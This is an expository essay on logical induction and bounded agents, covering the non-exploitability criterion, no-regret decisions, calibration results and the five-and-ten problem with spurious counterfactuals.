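# Non-exploitable beliefs and good decisions in bounded agents

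## Beliefs as market prices, and an agent that acts on them

A bounded agent has limited time and computing power, so it must act before it has worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Textbook decision theory does not fit such an agent well, because ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who holds a set of beliefs also sees all their logical consequences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who do not. It treated beliefs as prices in a betting market and required that no efficiently computable betting strategy make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. But an agent also has to act on its beliefs, and it is not obvious that an agent whose beliefs meet this standard will decide well.

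### Uncertainty about logic

Someone may know exactly which program a computer runs but not what it will print. The program's input may depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen. This is empirical uncertainty, and thinking alone can't remove it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the person has not had time to do the calculation. The answer already follows from the definition of pi, so there is nothing left to observe. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

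Probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematical facts. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Because φ is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and by the laws of probability a claim can never be less likely than something that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

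The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability makes the problem worse. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner would accept one by one at its own stated odds, but that together lose money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a bookmaker can make such a book against anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of ten per cent, which seems sensible for someone who has not calculated the digit. A bookmaker who has calculated it can make a certain profit on a bet that pays a dollar if φ is true, by buying the bet for ten cents if φ is true and selling it for ten cents if φ is false. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner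 lacks. A reasoner safe from every such bookmaker would have to know every logical truth.

Ian Hacking, and later Eells, wanted a weaker constraint that a limited reasoner could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues get one by setting stricter conditions for the bookmaker. It must compute its bets efficiently, and it must be able to keep winning without limit from a limited stake, so a single win is not enough.

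### The logical induction criterion

On each day n, the reasoner sets prices between zero and one for sentences in a formal language, and it must buy or sell shares at those prices. A share pays one dollar if its sentence is true, so a price of 0.75 represents a 75 per cent degree of belief. The sentences can describe computations as well as numbers ("this program prints 0 on input 12"). Bets are settled against a deductive process, which is a growing list of sentences that is finite on any given day. In the standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner should price sentences sensibly long before they appear on the list.

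While a sentence is still unproved, the definition gives its share a value in each world that remains open. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It remains open on day n if it makes every listed sentence true and respects the logical connectives, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. Many open worlds are impossible for some deeper reason, but the list does not yet rule them out.

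A trader is a rule that gives a strategy for each day n, which sets orders to buy and sell shares based on the prices so far. It must produce that strategy in time polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n). Buying k shares of φ on day n adds k × (φ − Pₙ(φ)) to the trader's holdings, where Pₙ(φ) is the day's price, φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and a negative k means selling. The trader exploits the market if the total value of its trades through day n, taken over every n and every world open on day n, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

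Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence appears on the list on day t. Before then, there are open worlds in which the trader loses everything it has spent, which is never more than 50 cents times t. From day t on, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from sentences that never get settled. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and that a share in φ costs 20 cents and a share in ψ costs 30 cents. Ten of each cost five dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, those shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every open world.

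The criterion allows a finite number of blunders, because a trader can make only a finite profit from them. A logical inductor that prices every sentence at zero on day 23 and then returns to normal is still a logical inductor. That is reasonable in a standard for learning, but it doesn't ensure that an agent with an important choice to make on day 23 will have sensible beliefs to base it on.

It is not obvious that unexploitable prices exist, because traders react to the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells there is a price at which it does neither. Their algorithm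 goes through a list containing every efficient trader, gives each a budget that caps its losses, and pools them, with smaller weights for later entries, into one large trader that makes unlimited profit if any member does. It then looks for prices at which the pool cannot profit. A rule could raise each price where the pool would buy and lower it where the pool would sell, keeping it between zero and one dollar. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, which cannot earn money in any world. A brute-force search finds fractions close enough to these prices that the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, hence less than a dollar over all time, which means no trader exploits the market. The procedure is computable but far too slow to run in practice.

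### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from the criterion, mostly by arguing that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could get rich. In the simplest case, the price of each sentence must converge to a limit, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, never holding more than one share, and make money on every swing. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at one, contradictions at zero, and sentences that the axioms leave undecided strictly in between. There is no computable bound on how long convergence takes, since a computer could use such a bound to decide whether any sentence has a proof.

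Limits are not much use to an agent that must act today. The result that prices reflect provable patterns early is more helpful. Suppose a computer can quickly write out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., and each has a proof, however long. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, tends to one. For example, imagine a very slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input, but this may take a very long time. The reasoner still comes to price "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" near one by day n, long before the proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims might begin to trust the next one. The prices of the three outcomes also come to add up to one, even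 while the reasoner cannot tell which outcome is right.

Where there is no pattern to find, the prices fall back on frequencies. The digits of pi are an example if the positions are chosen carefully. A trader can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a reasoner that kept giving ten per cent to "the nth digit is a 7" on day n would lose money without end. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that direct calculation soon becomes infeasible. Assume that no efficient rule, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence of these positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" on day n tends to 0.1. The price for each digit stays uncommitted until the reasoner can determine that digit, and then goes to zero or one.

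Unbiasedness is the guarantee closest to what people ordinarily want from a forecaster. It applies when an efficient rule selects infinitely many sentences from a quickly written sequence, each of which the axioms settle one way or the other. If the gap between the average price of the selected sentences and the fraction that are true converges, it converges to zero. If it never converges, it still keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. The gap can fail to converge if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each block are all true or all false depending on the parity of a digit the reasoner can't compute in time. The right price for each sentence is 50 per cent, but the fraction true so far will be far from 50 per cent most of the time. The gap does converge to zero when feedback is prompt, meaning that an efficient trader can find out how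 the earlier selected sentences turned out before the reasoner has to price the next.

An agent also needs beliefs about itself, and formal systems tend to run into paradox when they refer to themselves. A logical inductor prices sentences about its own current prices with an error that vanishes over time. If the sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", the inductor settles on prices so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side they will fall on. It also does not expect its prices to move in any particular direction later.

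### From prices to choices

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey addressed to mathematicians, describes a case where an agent would want such prices. Two programs that can read each other's code play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. One program has to choose before it has found a proof of what the other will do. It can put a price on "the other program cooperates". A price is not yet a move, however. On the standard account of choice, which *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) states for the study of language models, an agent needs preferences as well as beliefs. It takes the action a with the highest value of

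Σ P(θ | x) × u(a, θ),

where the sum runs over the possible states θ of the world, x is the agent's information, and u(a, θ) is how good it would be to do a in state θ.

A logical inductor provides most of what an agent needs to act on its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n of a quantity X between zero and one as the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". They define the probability of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at one because early prices may be higher for "φ and ψ" than for ψ. They also prove that the prices conditional on a fixed sentence form a logical inductor over the original axioms plus that sentence.

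Each day the agent chooses among a few actions and receives a payoff Uₙ between zero and one. It prices sentences about what it will do and what it will get, and for each action a it computes Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a], the expected payoff if its action Aₙ is a. (This is the fair price of a conditional contract, a bet that is called off if the agent does something else.) It takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The action and payoff then join the list of settled sentences, which can include more than theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, for instance, that some sentences could stand for the bits of a webcam image.

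Suppose an agent can either take 15 cents for certain or make a bet that pays a dollar if a particular digit of pi, too far out for it to compute, is a 7. If it gives the 7 a probability of 10%, and the same probability conditional on making the bet, it will take the 15 cents, because the bet's expected payoff is only 10 cents. Logical induction is a way of forming beliefs, and does not choose actions or even decide which questions are worth thinking about.

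An agent built like this follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which rates an action by the payoff the agent should expect given that it takes that action. The main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), rates an action by the payoff that taking it would cause. When a causal agent compares actions, it holds fixed its beliefs about anything those actions cannot influence, and works out what each action would cause given those beliefs. The formula above works this way if the agent cannot influence the states θ. The two theories agree on most everyday choices, but they disagree on a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

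In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) takes only the opaque box, because its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000 dollars, while the expected payoff of taking both is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or 11,000 dollars. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that the money is either already there or not. If the probability that the opaque box is full is p, taking it alone has an expected payoff of p × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both adds exactly a thousand dollars whatever p is, so the agent takes both. Defenders of CDT say that nothing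 the agent does now can change the contents of the box. Defenders of EDT reply that agents who take both boxes nearly always get only a thousand dollars.

When the agent is a computer program, the predictor can run the program or prove things about it. The agent's action is then a logical fact, which the agent is uncertain about while it deliberates. Asking what would happen if the agent did something else means asking about a logical impossibility, in which the program prints something other than its actual output. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sensible answers to such questions one mark of a good reasoner, but leave open whether logical inductors give them.

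Another difficulty arises even without predictors. The criterion takes a list of settled sentences as given and tests prices against it, but an agent's choices affect which sentences are on that list, because the payoffs it sees depend on what it chose. This raises the question of what, if anything, passing the test implies about the quality of those choices.

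## When non-exploitable beliefs are enough for good decisions

An agent with non-exploitable beliefs does decide well in the following kind of problem. Each day it takes one of two actions, a or b, whose payoffs Uₙ(a) and Uₙ(b) lie between zero and one. In the evening it learns the payoffs of both actions, and neither payoff depends on which action it took. A commuter who can drive to work by either of two roads is in roughly this position, because the evening news gives the travel times for both roads and one car makes no difference to the traffic.

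The agent in the previous section had to estimate its payoff given that it took a particular action. Here each action's payoff has a definite value whichever action the agent takes, so the agent can compute Eₙ[Uₙ(a)] and Eₙ[Uₙ(b)] directly and take the action with the higher expected payoff. Over many days it will earn at least as much on average as if it had taken a every day or b every day, as long as it handles near-ties carefully. Learning theorists would say that the agent has no average regret in the long run, where regret is the shortfall against the best fixed action.

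### Why a bad choice gives a trader a profit

Setting near-ties aside, suppose that on the days when the agent takes action a, action b pays ε more on average, for some ε > 0. The agent's prices determine its choice, so a trader that sees them can identify these days. On each one, the trader buys a contract that pays Uₙ(b) and sells one that pays Uₙ(a). Each contract is a bundle of shares in the sentences whose average price is the expected payoff. The agent took a because it priced a's payoff at least as high as b's, so the two trades together cost the trader nothing. That evening the trader receives Uₙ(b) and owes Uₙ(a), which leaves it ahead by at least ε on average.

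The trader may still lose money on any single day, but to exploit the market it has to keep its total losses bounded. It can start with one dollar and stake only a small fraction of its current wealth each time, so it never loses more than that dollar. If the fraction is small enough compared with ε, its wealth grows without limit. This works because both payoffs become known each evening, so the trader knows its wealth before it bets again. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the agent cannot keep choosing a when b is better on average.

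Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result behind this argument, which is a version of unbiasedness for expected payoffs. Write gₙ for the expected advantage of a over b, which is Eₙ[Uₙ(a)] − Eₙ[Uₙ(b)], and dₙ for the actual advantage, Uₙ(a) − Uₙ(b). Give each day a weight wₙ between zero and one, using an efficient rule that may depend continuously on the prices, and suppose that the weights add up to infinity. Feedback is prompt in this setting, so

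Σ wᵢ × (gᵢ − dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ → 0,

where the sums run over the days so far. Now put the weight on the days when the agent takes a. On those days gᵢ is never negative, so in the long run the average of dᵢ is not negative either, which means that a does at least as well as b on the days when the agent takes it. An agent that took b every day would differ only on those days, and would gain nothing by it.

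The weights can also pick out certain days, such as Mondays, so the agent does as well as someone who follows a rule like "take b on Mondays and a otherwise". With more than two actions, the argument applies to each pair. But it concerns only the long-run average, so a logical inductor may at first misestimate both payoffs for years.

### Two bets on the weather

Suppose that every morning an agent can take one of two free bets. The dry bet pays 60 cents if the day stays dry, and the wet bet pays 90 cents if it rains. If the chance of rain is p, the dry bet is worth 60 × (1 − p) cents and the wet bet is worth 90 × p cents, so the wet bet is better when p is above 40 per cent. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent values the dry bet at 42 cents and the wet bet at 27 cents, so it takes the dry bet.

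Suppose it actually rains on half of these days. The dry bet then pays 30 cents on average and the wet bet 45 cents. A trader sells the dry bet for 42 cents and buys the wet bet for 27 cents, keeping 15 cents. On a rainy day it collects another 90 cents, for a profit of 105 cents, and on a dry day it pays 60 cents, for a loss of 45 cents. It makes 30 cents a day on average, so prices like these cannot last.

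If it rains on 35 per cent of days instead, the agent is right to take the dry bet, even though its forecast is too low. The trader still makes 7.5 cents a day, so the price has to move, but the move will not change the agent's choice. The choice between these two bets depends only on whether the chance of rain is above or below 40 per cent.

### Near-ties

When the price of rain rises past 40 cents, the agent switches abruptly from one bet to the other. A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so no trader can bet on exactly the days when the agent takes a. The closest it can get is to scale its bets by a weight that rises steadily from zero to one as gₙ goes from zero to some small number δ. On days when gₙ is between zero and δ, the agent commits fully to a while the trader bets only in part, so the agent's losses on those days can go uncorrected. If such days are rare, they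 hardly affect the average.

If they are common, the agent can do very badly. Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of days, and the price of rain is 39.99 cents on rainy days and 40.01 cents on dry days. The agent takes the dry bet whenever it rains and the wet bet whenever it doesn't, so it never wins anything. It would have averaged 36 cents a day by taking either bet every day. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the forecast is 50.01 per cent on dry days and 49.99 per cent on rainy days, so anyone who trusts it carries an umbrella on the wrong days. By measures of error that vary continuously with the forecasts, these forecasts are off by only about 0.01 per cent.

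A logical inductor could not alternate between 39.99 and 40.01 cents like this forever, because a trader could switch from buying to selling within that gap. But the criterion alone does not rule out prices that converge to 40 cents so fast that every trader eventually fails to distinguish prices above 40 cents from prices below it. This happens with the sentence about its own price in the previous section.

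The agent can protect itself by randomising when the expected payoffs are close. It takes b if gₙ is below zero and a if gₙ is above δ, and in between it takes a with probability gₙ/δ. Its behaviour now varies continuously with prices, so its own probabilities of taking each action can serve as the weights in the theorem. It will sometimes take b when a looks slightly better, but this costs at most δ/4 a day on average, and it can make δ smaller as time goes on. (The payoffs must not depend on how the randomisation turns out.)

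Hartline and colleagues propose much the same remedy for forecasts, adding random noise to them. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days when the forecast is 30 per cent, and likewise for every other number. If the forecasts are on average a distance ε from calibrated ones, the noise reduces the worst-case loss from trusting them to the order of √ε. No other way of adjusting the forecasts afterwards improves this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For the umbrella forecasts, ε is 0.0001, so √ε is one per cent.

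### Calibrated forecasts

Research on calibration offers a separate argument, first developed for games, that good enough forecasts lead to good decisions. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies two players who play the same game repeatedly. Before each round, each player forecasts the other's move and chooses the best reply to that forecast. After the round, each player sees the other's move and can work out what each of its own possible moves would have earned.

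Foster and Vohra proved that if both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium can be described using an imaginary umpire, who draws a pair of moves from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by a rule such as "when told a, play b", provided the other follows the umpire's advice.

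The trader argument gives a single agent the same property, since the agent would have gained nothing by taking action b on the days when it took action a. The possible gain from such substitutions is its swap regret. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), forecasts are calibrated if and only if no agent who best-responds to them has any swap regret, whatever the agent's available actions and payoffs.

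Calibrated forecasts can also lead to bad decisions when players are indifferent between actions. Foster and Vohra assume that each player always breaks a tie in the same way, and they use matching pennies to show why this is needed. In this game, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player forecasts a 50 per cent chance in every round that the other will show heads. Both are then indifferent, so they could both show heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. The forecasts would be calibrated, but the coins would match every time. The losing player would have broken even by always showing heads.

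Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic rule gives calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of events. An opponent that can compute the forecast can make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra describe a randomised rule that becomes calibrated whatever the opponent does. A logical inductor needs no randomness because it only has to withstand traders whose orders vary continuously with its prices.

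Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, worked out how much miscalibration can cost a decision maker. A forecaster announces probabilities for T yes-or-no events. For each number p that it announces, let n(p) be the number of times it does so and m(p) the number of those times that the event happens. The calibration error Cal is the sum of |p × n(p) − m(p)| over all p. An agent whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 takes the action that would be best if each forecast were right. For every sequence of events, every sequence of forecasts and every such agent,

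regret ≤ 4 × Cal,

where the regret is the total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the agent's own total.

To prove the bound, take the rounds on which the forecast is p, and let q be the fraction of them on which the event happens. Changing the chance of the event from p to q changes any action's expected payoff by at most 2|p − q|. The agent's action is the best one for p. Its average payoff may be up to 2|p − q| lower than the forecast implied, and another action's may be up to 2|p − q| higher, so the agent falls short of the best action for q by at most 4|p − q| a round. Multiplying by n(p) and adding up over all p gives a total shortfall of at most 4 × Cal.

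A low mean squared error may not be enough for good decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who always says either 0 or 1, and is right 80 per cent of the time about events that happen half the time. The forecaster's mean squared error is 0.2, lower than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. Suppose an agent can bet on or against the event. A bet on it gains 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and a bet against it has the opposite payoffs. The agent earns an average of 0.3 a round by following the forecasts, but 0.4 by always betting on the event.

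Calibration is sufficient for good decisions but not necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues define U-calibration error as the largest regret of any agent with bounded payoffs, and give a randomised forecasting method that keeps it on the order of √T over T forecasts. In the worst case, calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.54, according to *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026). Swap regret is also easier to control than calibration error. For yes-or-no events, a method by Hu and Wu keeps swap regret to about √T for all agents at once, according to *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026).

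Zhao and colleagues proposed another weaker condition, decision calibration, in 2021. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) discusses a version for a single decision maker, in which the forecasts need only be right on average about the payoff of the action the decision maker chooses based on them. This does not in general prevent swap regret, because the forecasts can still be wrong about the payoffs of the other actions.

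A guarantee against swap regret means that the agent could not have done better by always replacing one action with another. The agent might still have done better with a different policy for turning forecasts into actions, as *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) points out about a line of work that includes the paper by Zhao and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Noarov and colleagues on sequential decisions. For example, forecasts of 45 and 60 per cent both lead to the wet bet, so swap regret does not distinguish between them. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts what the agent could have gained by treating the two forecasts differently.

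An agent with many actions has to forecast many payoffs. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, give a simple method for this. Each round, it stores an average of past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on for older ones, then picks one of the stored averages at random using the same kind of weights. When it forecasts d quantities between zero and one, the number of rounds it needs to bring the average error down to ε is of the order of d raised to a multiple of 1/ε. Earlier methods needed a number of rounds exponential in d. The new number is still large, since with ten actions and an ε of 0.1, even d to the power 1/ε is ten billion.

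The forecasting standard closest to logical induction is smooth calibration. If a trader buys f(p) shares at a price equal to the forecast p, its profit is f(p) × (x − p), where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Smooth calibration error is the largest total profit that any rule f could have earned over T rounds, where f(p) stays between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than p does. Qiao and Zheng (2024) showed that a forecaster can keep this error to the order of √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that no forecaster can improve on that order, by constructing an opponent that forces an expected error of at least (9/155) × √T.

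The opponent keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and makes the event more likely when the total is positive and less likely when it is negative. A forecaster can pull the total back towards zero only by biasing its forecasts in a way that another smooth rule can profit from. If the total reaches √T/3 in either direction, the opponent fixes all later outcomes so that the total cannot move back towards zero. The profit per round still falls towards zero, at a known rate. Logical inductors have only long-run guarantees, with poor bounds on how quickly those guarantees take hold.

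### Three assumptions

The favourable case rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the agent sees the payoffs of the actions it did not take. The trader that profits from a bad choice holds contracts on both payoffs. If the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, the contract on the other action's payoff never pays out, so nothing corrects its price if it is too low. An agent in the five-and-ten problem can therefore keep taking five dollars when it could take ten.

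Another assumption is that the agent's choice does not affect what it predicts. The commuter's choice of road does not change the travel times, but a predictor may fill a box according to the choice it expects the agent to make. The reward from b on days when the agent took a may then differ from the reward an agent that always took b would have received, so low regret no longer guarantees good decisions.

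The last assumption is that the agent doesn't have to decide what to compute. Every morning it has an expected payoff for each action, without spending any time on computing it. Without this assumption, an agent with an hour left before it must act would have to decide whether to spend that hour estimating the payoff of a, the payoff of b, or neither.

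## Why bets leave beliefs about untaken actions unconstrained

An agent that learns only the payoff of the action it took has to choose by its expected payoff given each action, Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a]. Bets on this expectation are conditional contracts, which neither make nor lose money on days when the agent takes a different action. The agent can therefore be wrong forever about an action it never takes without any trader profiting from the mistake.

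### Building a conditional contract

Traders in a logical inductor's market can trade only shares in sentences, but they can make a conditional contract out of two such trades. Let C be the condition, such as "the agent takes action a", and let X be the claim to bet on, such as "the payoff is above one half". Let p be the price of X given C, which is the price of "X and C" divided by the price of C. The trader buys one share of "X and C" and sells p shares of C.

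Suppose C costs 20 cents and "X and C" costs 5 cents, so p is 0.25. The trader buys one share of "X and C" for 5 cents and sells a quarter share of C for 5 cents, so the contract costs nothing to enter. It then pays as follows.

| | One share of "X and C" | p shares of C, sold | Total | Total if p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C true, X true | 1 | −p | 1 − p | gain of 75 cents |
| C true, X false | 0 | −p | −p | loss of 25 cents |
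| C false | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

When C is false, the total is zero whatever p is, so a trader who thinks X is almost certain given C and a trader who thinks it is almost impossible both break even.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an equivalent pair of bets, which David Lewis used in an argument about how people should update their beliefs. One bet pays a dollar if X and C are both true, and the other pays p dollars if C is false. Together they cost p dollars, so the buyer gets the money back if C is false.

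The expected payoff given an action is an average of such conditional prices, so a bundle of these contracts is a bet on the payoff. If the agent takes action a, the buyer receives the payoff minus its conditional price, up to a small rounding error. Otherwise the buyer neither receives nor owes anything.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it cares only about money. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, states this problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor. On day n the agent's action Aₙ is either 5 or 10, and its payoff is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, which is 0.5 or 1. The agent's code is

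Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10], and Aₙ = 10 otherwise.

One would hope that this agent learns to take 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which it settles on taking 5.

In Garrabrant's version of the standard algorithm, one of the pooled traders starts with most of the money. Every day it spends this money on conditional contracts that hold the expected payoff at about 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and about 0 if it takes 10. The agent therefore takes 5 and receives 0.5, as the trader predicted, so the trader loses nothing on those contracts. The contracts on taking 10 are void because the agent didn't take it. The trader still has all its money the next day and can do the same again.

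A trader who knows that taking 10 pays 1 can bet against these prices, but it has too little money to move them and it never collects. Traders can win money from one another on other sentences. But the rich trader loses nothing, and the whole pool can gain less than a dollar over all time, so the combined wealth of the others hardly grows. Nobody makes unlimited profits, and the prices meet the logical induction criterion. (The trader needs to know each day's result before the next day's bets. If results take longer to arrive, Garrabrant notes, it can use the same trick on a sparser sequence of days.)

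Suppose, as a simplification, that the bet on taking 10 works like a betting pool at a racetrack. Each trader divides all its money between "it pays 1" and "it pays 0" in proportion to how likely it thinks each is. If the agent takes 10, the traders who backed the right result share the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on it. If the agent takes 5, every trader gets its money back. The expected payoff of taking 10 is the fraction of the pool on "it pays 1".

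The rich trader has 99 dollars and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that taking 10 yields 1. Its rival has one dollar and is certain that taking 10 yields 1. They stake 9.90 and 1.00 dollars on this outcome, a total of 10.90 out of 100 dollars, so the agent expects 0.109 from taking 10. Both traders know that taking 5 yields 0.5. The table compares what happens when the agent chooses for itself with what would happen if someone made it take 10 every day.

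| Morning of | Agent chooses: rich trader | Rival | Expected payoff of 10 | Agent made to take 10: rich trader | Rival | Expected payoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $99.00 | $1.00 | 0.109 | $99.00 | $1.00 | 0.109 |
| Day 2 | $99.00 | $1.00 | 0.109 | $90.83 | $9.17 | 0.183 |
| Day 3 | $99.00 | $1.00 | 0.109 | $49.75 | $50.25 | 0.552 |
| Day 4 | $99.00 | $1.00 | 0.109 | $9.01 | $90.99 | 0.919 |

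If the agent took 10 twice, its expected payoff from taking 10 would rise above 0.5, and from then on it would take 10 by choice. This is why the usual first remedy is forced exploration, a rule that makes the agent try each action now and then. Without such a rule, the agent never takes 10, so the rival still has only its original dollar despite being right every day.

The agent does correct beliefs that are too optimistic, because they lead it to try the action. If it expected a payoff of 1 from taking 5, it would take 5 and receive 0.5. Anyone who had paid 1 for a share of that payoff would lose 50 cents. Excessive pessimism isn't corrected this way, because it keeps the agent from taking the action and seeing the evidence.

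Garrabrant showed that some logical inductors fail in this way and others do not. If the rival had started with the 99 dollars, the agent would have expected 0.991 from taking the 10 and would have taken it from the first day. Both sets of prices meet the logical induction criterion, so meeting it does not ensure that an agent takes the larger note.

### Dividing by a small probability

The price of X given C is the price of "X and C" divided by the price of C. If C has price q, an error of e in the price of "X and C" therefore becomes an error of e/q in the price of X given C. For example, if the price of "X and C" is too low by a hundredth of a cent, the price of X given C falls by only 0.0002 when C costs 50 cents, but it can fall from 1 to 0 when C costs a hundredth of a cent.

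If an agent always takes 5, the price of "the agent takes 10" falls toward zero. Suppose a trader sells one share of that sentence every day. It collects the day's price and never has to pay out, and because each share settles before the next is sold, it never risks more than a dollar. The criterion requires this trader's profits to stay bounded, so the prices over all days must add up to a finite amount, as they would if the price on day n were 1/n² dollars.

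This also limits what anyone can earn by correcting the market's estimate of what taking 10 pays. A trader who knows that it pays 1 can sell shares in "the agent takes 10 and gets nothing", since that sentence is certainly false. But those shares should cost no more than shares in "the agent takes 10", so selling one a day brings in only a finite amount in total. Yet the market's expected payoff for taking 10 can be wrong by a full dollar every day.

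If the price of C reaches zero, the ratio is 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that knows what it will do faces this division whenever it considers doing something else. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that rating whole policies instead of single actions does not avoid the problem, because a policy the agent does not follow also has probability zero. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues more generally, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability, since things that could happen may have probability zero.

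Demski and Garrabrant argue that a small probability of taking an action makes the conditional belief about it well defined but not necessarily sensible. They are answering a reply people often make, that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, if only because its hardware might fail. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and goes left. Its belief may be accurate for the days when it goes right, but the agent wants to know what would happen if it chose to go right with its circuits intact, and it can't learn that from days when they are damaged.

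Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem "spurious counterfactuals". A false belief about an untaken action makes the action look bad, so the agent does not take it and never gets the feedback that would correct the belief. In agents that choose by searching for proofs, the belief can even help make itself formally true.

### Replies to the construction

In the comments on Garrabrant's post, William_S suggested giving money to new traders whenever the agent faces a decision. These traders would bet on each action, keeping its probability above some minimum. He hoped this would make the troublesome trader lose its wealth. Sam Eisenstat replied that it would not, because the trader's conditional contracts neither make nor lose money when the agent takes 5, regardless of the probability the market gave to 10. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10.

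The proposal would also violate the logical induction criterion. Suppose the new traders hold the price of "the agent takes 10" at five cents while the agent goes on taking 5. Anyone can then sell them a share each day and keep the five cents. The seller makes unlimited profit at limited risk, and whoever keeps funding the new traders pays for it.

Eisenstat's own suggestion was to tie the market's prices more strictly to proofs. In this problem, "if the agent takes 10, its payoff is 1" has a short proof. A logical inductor will eventually price that sentence near a dollar, but on a given day the price might be only 99.99 cents. That leaves a hundredth of a cent for "the agent takes 10 and its payoff is not 1". If "the agent takes 10" also costs only a hundredth of a cent, the agent may expect a payoff of 0 from taking 10. Eisenstat would require prices to obey the rules for "and", "or" and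 "not" exactly, and to give probability one to everything already proved. Then "the agent takes 10 and its payoff is not 1" has price zero, and the agent expects a payoff of 1 from taking 10 as long as the probability of taking it is above zero.

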